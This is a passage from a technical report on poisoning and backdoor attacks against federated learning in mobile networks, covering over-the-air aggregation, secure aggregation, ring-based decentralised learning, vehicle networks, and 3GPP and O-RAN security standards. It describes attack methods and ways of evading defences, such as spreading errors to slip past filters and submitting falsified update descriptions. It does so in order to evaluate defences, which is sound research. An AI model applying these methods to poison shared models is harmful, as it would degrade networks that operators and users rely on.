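A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the estimation error acts like extra random noise. If *e* is the squared error relative to the channel's power, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the highest possible data rate in bits per second per hertz is roughly

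$$\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{e+1/\text{SNR}}\right).$$

The table uses the errors from the earlier one-parameter illustration, in which falsifying 20% of the labels caused a 4% error with collusion and a 16% error with reversal.

| Squared error | Rate on a strong link (SNR = 100) | Rate on a weak link (SNR = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 4.4 | 0.97 |
| 16% | 2.8 | 0.90 |

The same 16% error costs the strong link 58% of its data rate but the weak link only 10%.

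But poisoning can produce systematic errors rather than random ones. In the one-parameter illustration, reversal makes every estimate 0.6 times its correct value. A receiver that divides the received signal by this estimate gets symbols that are too large but have the correct phase. With QPSK, it would still decode them correctly, despite the 16% error. With QAM16 or QAM64, it could confuse symbols of different amplitudes. If the attack were strong enough to make the estimates negative, the phase would be wrong by half a turn, and even QPSK would fail.

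Experiments without attackers also give mixed results on whether more accurate channel estimates reduce transmission errors. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a system that switches between estimators to reduce the error had a squared error of about 4.1%, compared with 4.6% for a standard statistical estimator. However, 33% to 39% of the switching system's data blocks failed, compared with 16% to 17% for the standard estimator. In *Deep Learning-Aided 5G Channel Estimation* (2021), estimators with different squared errors had almost indistinguishable bit error rates. But in *Multi-Agent Orchestration of 3GPP Channel Estimators* (2026), more accurate estimators also produced fewer bit errors, in a test with QPSK and one antenna at each end.

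Bad estimates can also cause harm through beamforming. *On Channel Model to Bridge the Gap between MIMO Design and Performance* (2026) finds that realistic estimation errors reduce the benefit of detailed channel reports over simpler ones, especially when signals are weak. A poisoned estimator could therefore remove much of the benefit of many antennas.

The closest evidence on poisoning comes from a receiver that trains alone, without federated learning. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attacker who disturbs the pilot symbols from which a receiver repeatedly learns to decode data. The attacker does not know the receiver's neural network, so it designs the disturbance using a substitute network trained on intercepted pilots. The receiver learns from 200 pilot symbols at a time and then decodes 50,000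 data symbols.

The attack increased the symbol error rate by up to 3.09 decibels, or about double if the figure is a ratio of error rates. The effect was strongest when the channel changed quickly and the hardware distorted the signal. Training on 1,000 pilots instead of 200 reduced the damage for most receivers, but left less room for user data. In a federated system, averaging the poisoned model with models from honest stations could weaken such an attack but would also spread it.

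Mobile networks can absorb moderate errors by resending failed blocks and switching to slower, more robust modulation when too many blocks fail, so users would probably notice lower speeds before their connections dropped. An operator that saw this could return to a conventional estimator, which has no trained parameters to poison. If the sleep controller were poisoned, the operator could keep every small station awake, which restores capacity but gives up the energy savings.

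## What if no station can inspect each update separately?

The median, Krum and the other filters need each client's parameters separately, but in some proposed designs no aggregator has them. In over-the-air aggregation, the clients transmit at the same time and the base station receives only the sum of their signals. In secure aggregation, cryptography hides everything except the sum. Decentralised learning has no aggregator, and each client receives models from only some of the others.

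### Adding updates in the air

Normally each client transmits in its own slot of time or frequency, so 40 clients need 40 slots. In over-the-air aggregation they share one. Each client scales its radio wave by the value it wants to send, and the waves add up at the receiver. For a single parameter, the base station receives

$$y = \sum_{k} h_k a_k g_k + n,$$

where *g*<sub>k</sub> is client *k*'s update, *h*<sub>k</sub> its channel, *a*<sub>k</sub> the amplitude it transmits with, and *n* noise. Honest clients usually set *a*<sub>k</sub> = *b*/*h*<sub>k</sub>, a method called channel inversion, so that every update arrives with the same strength *b*. Dividing *y* by *b* and by the number of clients then gives the plain average plus some noise.

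Suppose nine clients send 1 and a tenth sends −1. The sum is 8, which is also the sum if all ten send 0.8. The median is 1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so it can't be calculated from the sum alone. Krum fails too, because it needs the distances between clients' updates, and the sum doesn't contain them. Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang (2025), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, list the median and trimmed mean among the functions that researchers still have to find a way to compute over the air.

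A client's weight in the sum is *h*<sub>k</sub>*a*<sub>k</sub>, so it depends on transmit power. Honest clients must keep *b* low enough for the client with the worst channel to reach it, so most transmit well below their maximum. A hostile client can ignore this limit and use full power. For ten clients with randomly fading channels, the formulas in *BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) imply that a full-power attacker's signal arrives 2.8 times as strong as an honest client's on average. An attacker with a stronger amplifier or a better channel has even more influence, and one such attacker can be enough to stop training from converging.

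The paper's remedy is for honest clients to transmit at full power too. If all clients have similar channels and the same power limit, an honest majority then outweighs the attackers. With channel inversion, the paper gives a limit of about 1.5 attackers in ten, but this leaves out a factor of two, and the paper's own convergence condition gives 2.6. In a simulation with handwritten digits and ten clients, channel inversion worked with three attackers and failed with four, while full power still converged with four.

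Full power reduced accuracy by about 2% when nobody attacked. The loss could be larger in a real cell, because clients near the base station would dominate the sum, and the simulation gave all clients similar data. An attacker could also break the power limit.

### Sorting clients into groups

A base station can regain some ability to compare clients by dividing them into groups and giving each group its own slot. It then receives several sums instead of one. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, build on this idea with a scheme called FedSAC. Zero trust means that the system never takes a device's honesty for granted and keeps checking it. In each round:

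1. The devices in each group transmit together, and the server receives one sum per group.
2. As in FLTrust, the server compares each sum's direction with that of an update from its own clean data, and discards any sum that differs too much.
3. A device's reputation rises if its group passes this test and falls if its group fails.
4. The server treats the devices with the lowest reputations as hostile, gives them zero weight and puts them together in the next round.

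The last step matters because one hostile device can spoil its whole group. Yao and colleagues simulate 40 devices, six of them hostile (15%). Sorting the devices at random into five groups of eight would leave only 1.2 groups free of hostile devices on average, while putting all six hostile devices in one group would leave four. With two groups of 20, random sorting would leave a group free of hostile devices in only 2% of rounds. This fits the simulation, in which FedSAC worked best with two groups and random sorting needed five. Fewer groups also take up fewer slots.

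In the tests, each device held images from only one class. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FedSAC was about 4.5% more accurate than random grouping when the hostile devices reversed their gradients. It also reached the same accuracy in 47.5% fewer rounds. On CIFAR-10, its advantage was between 5.9% and 7.1% across three attacks: reversed gradients, random values and false labels. FedSAC's accuracy was close to that of attack-free training on MNIST, but the gap was larger on CIFAR-10.

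The scheme assumes a trusted server that has clean data and knows how many devices are hostile. Yao and colleagues argue that reputation will eventually expose every hostile device, whatever its attack. But their argument requires groups with hostile devices to fail the direction test more often than clean groups, which almost never fail. An attacker whose update points in a normal direction could keep its group from failing more often. Each device's weight and reputation also depend on the gradient size it reports, which the scheme cannot check. A hostile device might transmit in another group's slot and spoil that group's sum, so that honest devices lose reputation.

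Some evidence suggests that stealthier attacks get through. In *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of FedSAC against four backdoor attacks, with six of 20 clients hostile. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 77% to 97% of inputs containing the trigger, compared with about 10% by chance. Their version always keeps the best three of five groups, so it must accept a poisoned group whenever fewer than three are clean. The original FedSAC, which sets a threshold instead, might have done better.

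In one alternative, each client describes its update before sending it, for example by giving its size and how much of the change falls on a few parameters. Updates from the half of the clients whose descriptions score best are combined over the air. The next 30% send their updates individually, and the server inspects them layer by layer. The server excludes the remaining 20%, even if nobody is attacking.

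This is one of the few defences tested on radio signals. The task was to recognise 11 types of modulation in the software-generated RadioML signals. The defence cut the backdoors' success rate from 70–100% without a defence to 10–13%, close to the 9% expected by chance, and accuracy hardly changed.

But the defence relies on clients describing their updates truthfully. Ma, Lee and colleagues assume a trusted reporting interface that ties each description to the update the client sends. Without one, a hostile client could describe a harmless update and transmit a harmful one, and the base station would receive only the sum of the updates.

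### Hiding updates for privacy

Secure aggregation also prevents the inspection of individual updates, but does so deliberately, to keep the aggregator from using them to infer clients' data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a version in which pairs of clients share random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients agree on the secret number 57. The first has an update of 1 and sends 1 + 57 = 58. The second has an update of −1 and sends −1 − 57 = −58. The aggregator can add these to get the correct total, 0, but cannot determine either client's update.

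*Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) classifies over-the-air aggregation as a form of secure aggregation, since both reveal only the sum of the clients' updates. When secure aggregation uses masks, the messages are digital, so a client gains nothing by transmitting at higher power, but it can still hide an update of 1,000 under its mask. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) accordingly warns that secure aggregation does not prevent poisoning by itself.

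One response is group testing, which looks for hostile clients by checking combined updates from different groups. It resembles the grouping in FedSAC, and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites work on it. Smaller groups make a hostile client easier to find but reveal more about each member.

Another response is to compute the median from many sums instead of one. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) does this with a series of secret votes. For each parameter, the protocol proposes a value, and every client votes 1 if its parameter is at or below that value and 0 otherwise. The protocol reveals only the total, with some noise added for privacy. If more than half the clients voted 1, the protocol next proposes a lower value; otherwise, it proposes a higher one.

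In the earlier example, nine stations send values from 0.96 to 1.04 and a tenth sends −1. The search covers −2 to 2, so the first vote is on 0. Only the hostile station is below 0, so the search moves up. The next vote is on 1, which gets six of the ten votes, so the search moves down. After nine votes, ignoring the noise, the answer is within 0.01 of the correct value. The hostile station can lie every time, but it never counts more than once in each vote because the protocol replaces any vote other than 0 or 1 with 0.

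Clients could in principle hold the same votes over the air, but a hostile client could then cast 50 votes by transmitting 50 times as strongly.

The protocol tolerates hostile clients if they make up less than a quarter of the total. Touat and colleagues designed it for networks of up to a million participants, where a little noise in each count hardly matters, but among ten stations, noise of one or two votes could change the outcome. At this precision, the small channel estimator of about 5,600 parameters that Fang and colleagues simulated would also need roughly 50,000 secret counts per round.

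An operator that owns all its stations may not need to hide the updates from its macro station. It already has access to the data at each small station, so hiding the updates would protect little and would disable its filters. The choice is harder when several companies share a network, because they have reason both to hide their data from one another and to check one another's updates.

### Passing models around a ring

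In decentralised learning, clients can inspect the individual models they receive from one another. But each client receives only some of the models, and if the links are analogue, the copies are noisy. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies how this noise helps an attacker.

They arrange 100 nodes in a ring. Each node in turn combines models from the nodes before it, trains the result on its own data and sends it to the nodes after it. Every transmission adds random noise to every parameter, and the next node trains on the noisy copy and passes it on with more noise. Training removes part of the old noise at each step, so the noise variance settles at about

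$$v \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta\kappa},$$

where *σ*² is the variance added by one link, *q* the number of models a node averages, *η* the step size and *κ* the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly training pulls a parameter back.

The step size normally shrinks during training, which increases the accumulated noise. In the experiments it falls from 0.03 to about 0.002 over 500 rounds. With *σ* = 0.01, *κ* = 1 and no averaging, the typical error in a parameter grows from about 0.04 to 0.16, which is 16 times the error from one link. Averaging 33 models would reduce that error to about 0.03.

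If nodes choose models by their loss, an attacker can exploit the noise that accumulates in each honest model. Averaging many honest models cancels much of this noise. Sinha and colleagues assume that the hostile nodes know all the honest models. In their "hidden attack", each hostile node sends the average of those models with a large error in one parameter. The error hardly affects the loss because the model has roughly 90,000 parameters, while the reduced noise lowers it. The attacker's model can therefore have a lower loss than any honest one, and the nodes that choose it pass the error on.

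Their defence, FedSharp, has each node collect models from the 66 nodes before it, twice the number of hostile nodes the defence has to withstand. The node compares each model with the coordinate-wise median and rejects it if one parameter deviates far more than the rest. Of the remaining models, it averages the 33 with the lowest loss on its own data. During local training, penalties make the node's model less sensitive to noise and keep it near that average.

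With 33 of the 100 nodes Byzantine, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 29.4% to 38.1% for Basil, an earlier method that takes only the best-scoring model. The ranges cover the hidden attack and a cruder one that sends random values, each with IID and non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached only 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil 10.0% to 30.5%, where guessing would give 10%. In one of those tests, FedSharp scored 33.0%, barely more than the 31.6% for a Basil variant that also shares some data. According to the paper, a single run cannot establish so small a difference. Both datasets contain images, so the results do not show how well the method would protect a channel estimator.

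The large gap on MNIST is also mostly due to noise. Basil rejected all the random models, and its accuracy fell in much the same way when no node was hostile. Basil also received models from only ten nodes, so FedSharp's advantage requires many more transmissions.

An attacker may be able to evade the test for a single unusual parameter easily by spreading the same error over more parameters. Under the published threshold, about 0.7% of them, or some 630, would be enough. That would leave only the loss ranking to detect the false model, and the paper does not test whether it could.

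### Poisoned labels among vehicles

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) examines data poisoning in a network whose connections keep changing. Each vehicle learns to recognise messages from a flooding attack, using a public dataset of safety messages between vehicles. Of the 100 vehicles in the network, 94 have data. Each vehicle averages its model with those of the vehicles in direct range, so what it learns can spread further in later rounds.

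The attacker reverses all the training labels at some of the vehicles. The table gives the accuracy over all the vehicles with data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle alone, no attack | 68.1% | 47.2% |
| Shared, no attack | 80.0% | 70.4% |
| Shared, 25 vehicles poisoned | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| Shared, 47 vehicles poisoned | 66.2% | 41.9% |
| Shared, 70 vehicles poisoned | 53.1% | 31.5% |

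Sharing still gave better results than training alone on clean data when a quarter of the vehicles were poisoned, but slightly worse results when half were. The vehicles used plain averaging, so these results are for an undefended network.

Demir and colleagues report that the false labels spread over several hops and gradually corrupted vehicles that the attacker had not touched. Repeated averaging would be expected to cause this, but the published figures do not measure it directly. The average accuracies include the poisoned vehicles, and the paper does not break accuracy down by distance from them.

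In these tests the attacker poisoned the vehicles that were most accurate on their own, which it could hardly know in advance. An attacker might observe by radio which vehicles have the most connections, and choosing those lowered average accuracy slightly more at 25 vehicles, to 72.0%.

Jamming could make the damage much worse. With 47 vehicles poisoned, average accuracy was 66.2%. It fell to 48.4%, about the same as guessing between two answers, when the attacker also blocked the models sent to the 25 vehicles that had gained the highest accuracy from sharing. But when the attacker poisoned and jammed the same 47 well-connected vehicles, accuracy was slightly higher than with poisoning alone, probably because jamming also kept some poisoned models from spreading.

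## What do mobile standards require, and is any of this deployed?

The standards body 3GPP has standardised federated learning between data-analysis functions in the core network. That standard does not cover training a shared channel estimator across base stations. 3GPP's security requirements for federated learning control who may take part, but do little about a legitimate participant whose data are false.

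### Federated learning in the 5G core

The core network is the set of servers behind the base stations. It sets up connections, tracks handsets and applies the operator's policies. Since Release 15, the first set of 5G standards, it has included the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which collects data from other parts of the network and turns them into statistics and predictions.

Bakhshi, Sama and colleagues explain in *Advanced Technologies for Network Automation and AI/ML in 3GPP Release 18* that operators could run several NWDAFs under Release 17, but these did not interact, and each had to train its models from scratch on whatever data it could reach. Release 18 lets them train a model together in the usual rounds of federated learning. Each NWDAF first registers its capabilities in the core's directory, which the NWDAF acting as aggregator searches for suitable clients. Training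 ends when the loss is low enough, the rounds run out, or whoever asked for the model is satisfied with its accuracy.

An early version of 3GPP's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* does not specify how the aggregator should combine the results, so an operator following it could use FedAvg, a median or any other rule.

The table compares this arrangement with the one that Fang and colleagues simulated.

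| | Federated learning in the 5G core | Federated channel estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | NWDAFs, for example in different regions | Small base stations |
| Aggregator | Another NWDAF | A macro base station |
| Training data | Records such as traffic and handset movements | Received pilots and CSI |
| Use of the model | Predictions for other network functions | Decoding signals and steering beams |
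| Status | Part of Release 18 | Research, with attacks tested in simulation |

Zheng and Li attacked models that forecast traffic, a task closer to an NWDAF's work than channel estimation is, although the clients in their study were base stations.

Release 18 also introduces accuracy monitoring, which could reveal some kinds of poisoning. The NWDAF compares its predictions with what later happened, then reports how many it checked and what share were correct. If accuracy is poor, it can signal other network functions to stop using the predictions and can retrain the model.

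This works best for a forecast of traffic or movement, because the true value soon becomes known, whereas the true channel never does.

Backdoors would also be hard to notice. Suppose a model normally gets 950 of every 1,000 predictions right, and a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 1,000 inputs. The backdoor causes at most one extra error per 1,000 predictions, while chance alone typically changes the number of correct predictions by about seven.

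Even when accuracy clearly falls, an operator can't tell from the overall figure which client is responsible, and retraining with the same clients could poison the model again. The aggregator can remove clients during training, but Bakhshi and colleagues describe this as a way to ensure that clients have enough data and computing power. An operator could use it to remove a suspected attacker, but would need its own method of finding one.

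### Which radio tasks has 3GPP studied?

3GPP has separately studied machine learning for the radio link. Bakhshi and colleagues list three uses from that work: CSI feedback, beam management and positioning. In CSI feedback, a handset compresses channel information and reports it to the base station. Beam management chooses the transmission direction, and positioning locates a handset. None of these is channel estimation from pilots, and none requires federated learning.

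All three still depend on radio measurements that an attacker could falsify. According to 3GPP's *Clean Up for TR 33.784* (2024), a draft from a Release 19 security study, an NWDAF may train the positioning model that a location server uses. The training data can come from the location server or a central data store. The draft's requirements cover who may retrieve the model and the data, but not whether the measurements are true.

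3GPP's discussions about collecting data from handsets have had a similar focus. A radio group asked the security group about user consent for collecting handset data to train models on the network side. The security group's members could not agree on an answer, according to the *Tdoc List* (2026) from its February 2026 meeting. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026) summarises a related study of how to transfer data for training models on the handset side. The study's main issues include user consent, authorising the connection and protecting data in transit. A hostile handset with a valid subscription could meet requirements on all of these and still report false CSI.

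### Does anyone train channel estimators this way?

It is unclear from the standards whether any operator has tried federated channel estimation, because a vendor that supplies both the small stations and the macro station could add shared training to its own software without a standard. Release 18 allows NWDAFs from different vendors to train together, but this doesn't prove that the feature is in use, since each operator decides whether to use it.

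*From Telemetry to Intelligence* explains that models in open radio networks are usually trained centrally, in the management layer, which has a view of the whole network, and then deployed to the components that need them. Federated channel estimation would instead train them close to the radio, in or near the distributed unit.

Researchers have proposed small applications called dApps that run there and make decisions in under 10 milliseconds. They are partly meant to use detailed local data without sending all of it to a distant controller. A dApp could therefore be a natural place to train a channel estimator, but the survey describes dApps as an emerging extension from the research literature.

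Central training has a security advantage because the operator can inspect all the raw measurements in one place, but Fang and colleagues found that reversal still works against it.

### Why authorisation does not stop poisoning

3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (TR 33.738, 2023) considers the risks of federated learning with unauthorised participants. An unauthorised client could harm the shared model, and could also obtain the model or sensitive training data. A network data analytics function (NWDAF) that joins an unauthorised group could waste its computing power, and the group might infer details of its data from the parameters it sends.

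The study therefore calls for two authorisations, one for the aggregator to include a client and one for the client to join the group.

3GPP sets its binding rules in specifications, not in reports like this one, which examine problems. The main 5G security specification is TS 33.501, also available as ETSI's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* (2024). Its Annex X.9 covers authorising federated learning clients and has almost the same title as the issue in the 2023 study.

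According to the 3GPP draft from 2024, this authorisation relies on a vendor identifier and an interoperability indicator, which is a list of approved vendors. The draft shows how such a check works in a proposal that adapts the closely related procedure for retrieving models:

1. The NWDAF that holds the model tells the core's directory which vendors may have it for each type of prediction.
2. Another network function registers its own vendor identifier and asks the directory for an access token, a digital pass for that model.
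3. The directory issues the token if the vendor is on the list.
4. The NWDAF checks the token before it hands over the model.

These steps do not check the content of the training data. Suppose an operator used the same kind of check for ten small base stations, and hostile handsets surrounded one of them. That station would still have an approved vendor and a valid token, so the aggregator would accept its parameters even though most of its data could be false. Encrypting the link would protect the parameters from changes in transit, but it would not remove the effect of false training data.

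Authorisation makes some attacks harder. A token check would reject a fake station that lacked valid credentials, but not a captured station or a fake one with copied credentials like those in the KT fraud.

The 2023 study comes closer to the problem of poisoned clients in discussing misbehaving network functions (NFs). 3GPP warns that if an NF's internal data become corrupted, "the assumption of trust on that NF becomes invalid", even if the NF has passed authentication and authorisation.

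But the study's examples of misbehaviour are failed attempts to use other services, unusually heavy use of computing resources, and floods of messages. A client with poisoned data need not do any of these. It can send the expected number of messages, with parameters in the correct format.

The study calls for the NWDAF to detect abnormal functions from the data they supply, but leaves the detection method to whoever builds the system. If several NWDAFs trained the detector together, an attacker might be able to poison it too.

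### Training with outside companies

Federated learning in Release 18 is horizontal, meaning that all the clients hold the same kinds of data about different places or handsets, as base stations would when training a channel estimator. For Release 19, 3GPP studied vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different kinds of data about the same handsets. An operator might know where a handset is, while a video company knows how well its videos play on it. The two can train a joint model by exchanging intermediate results, such as losses and gradients, without sharing the raw data.

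This brings outside companies into the training. The 3GPP draft has a gateway at the edge of the core check them before they reach an NWDAF. It examines four security issues and lists 17 possible solutions:

| Issue | Possible solutions |
|---|---|
| Who may retrieve positioning models and their training data | 4 |
| Who may take part in vertical federated learning | 6 |
| How to match records without revealing users' identities | 6 |
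| How to protect messages during training | 1 |

The last issue includes a form of poisoning, because an attacker who altered gradients being sent to another participant could make the model less accurate. The draft calls for integrity protection, which lets the receiver detect such changes, and for protection against someone resending old messages. Neither protection would help if an authorised company computed false gradients itself.

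Robust aggregation would also be harder to apply in vertical federated learning. Each participant usually trains its own part of the model on data that the others lack, so there may be no comparable values from which to take a median.

### Where the 6G security study stands

GCOT (2026), a coalition of governments that works on telecommunications policy, expects 6G networks to support AI natively, both to improve performance and to offer new services. Ericsson argues that each new generation of mobile networks needs a new threat assessment, because even small changes to a system can introduce unexpected risks.

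3GPP has started that assessment in TR 33.801-01. Version 0.3.0 of its *Study on Security for the 6G System* (February 2026) lists seven areas of work, including the radio network, roaming and the collection of data for security monitoring, but not AI. Much of the draft is still blank, and some sections contain only a heading and a note that details will follow. The lack of any rule on poisoning may therefore reflect the early stage of the work rather than a decision to exclude it.

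In October 2025, Huawei, HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed that 3GPP add AI to the study. The new area would cover threats to and from AI in 6G, and the authorisation of network components that use it. Their proposal left the design and security of the algorithms themselves outside 3GPP's scope, so each vendor would choose its own defences against poisoning, such as taking the median of clients' updates or filtering the data.

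In February 2026, fourteen organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and China Mobile, tried again with *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), which is a proposal to 3GPP, not agreed 3GPP text. It does not mention poisoning, and its sections on threats and requirements are empty. The proposed area is missing from version 0.3.0, although that version includes other text the group approved at the same meeting.

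The proposed area would follow the AI design of the 6G core, which 3GPP had not settled as of May 2026. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* describes the two approaches under consideration. One would add AI agents that take requests from users or applications and operate existing network functions as tools. The radio design was also unfinished in mid-2026, when Microwave Journal reported that 3GPP had completed its first 6G radio study, on scenarios and requirements, and was continuing with others.

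The February meeting also discussed hostile base stations, but without reference to machine learning. Samsung and SK Telecom proposed studying how to protect the information that 6G stations broadcast. Members disagreed about whether to include false base stations, which a three-year study had already covered. Huawei and Qualcomm objected, and the 3GPP record shows that the group did not adopt the proposal. Such protection could help a handset avoid a false station, but an aggregator would still need to check who joins the training.

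A separate 5G study covers base stations that reach the core over a wireless link. Nokia and Samsung complained that other companies had blocked their text on detecting compromised stations, even though such detection was part of the study's agreed plan. Ericsson objected that one detection proposal looked more like guidance for implementers. The group did approve a solution from Huawei for the same issue.

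### The O-RAN Alliance's threat model

The O-RAN Alliance is the industry group that writes specifications for open radio networks. Its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) covers poisoning by attackers who insert or change training examples and by attackers who deliberately mislabel them. Reversed CSI would be a form of mislabeling. The data at risk include measurements from the distributed unit, where most channel estimation takes place.

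The threat model also divides data poisoning by how much the attacker knows. The last column adds a possible attacker for each case.

| Type | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | Possible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Only the model's inputs and outputs | Feed in false data from a compromised source | A handset that always reports the same CSI |
| Grey-box | Some details of the model, learned by querying a database | Choose false data that do more harm to that model | A malicious xApp with access to the database |
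| White-box | The full algorithm and its settings | Poison the model slowly, so that detection is difficult | Someone with inside access to the training software |

The entries on model poisoning fit federated learning less well, because they describe an attacker who gains access to a trained model's parameter file or to the code that trains or runs the model. A hostile client doesn't need that access, because sending parameters is its normal role. The threat model's list of weaknesses that make parameter poisoning possible includes poor access control, inadequate monitoring and a lack of controls against poisoning.

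The document is a technical report with no binding requirements. It sets out 17 security principles, including mutual authentication, access control, secure storage, isolation, monitoring and robustness. None of their titles mentions training data or machine-learning models. Most of the principles would help keep intruders out or limit what they can reach, but a hostile handset can report false CSI over its normal connection without breaking in.

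The recoverability and backup principle could help after an attack, because an operator with saved copies could restore an earlier model. The operator would first have to work out when the poisoning began, which would be hardest in the slow attacks that the O-RAN ALLIANCE describes.
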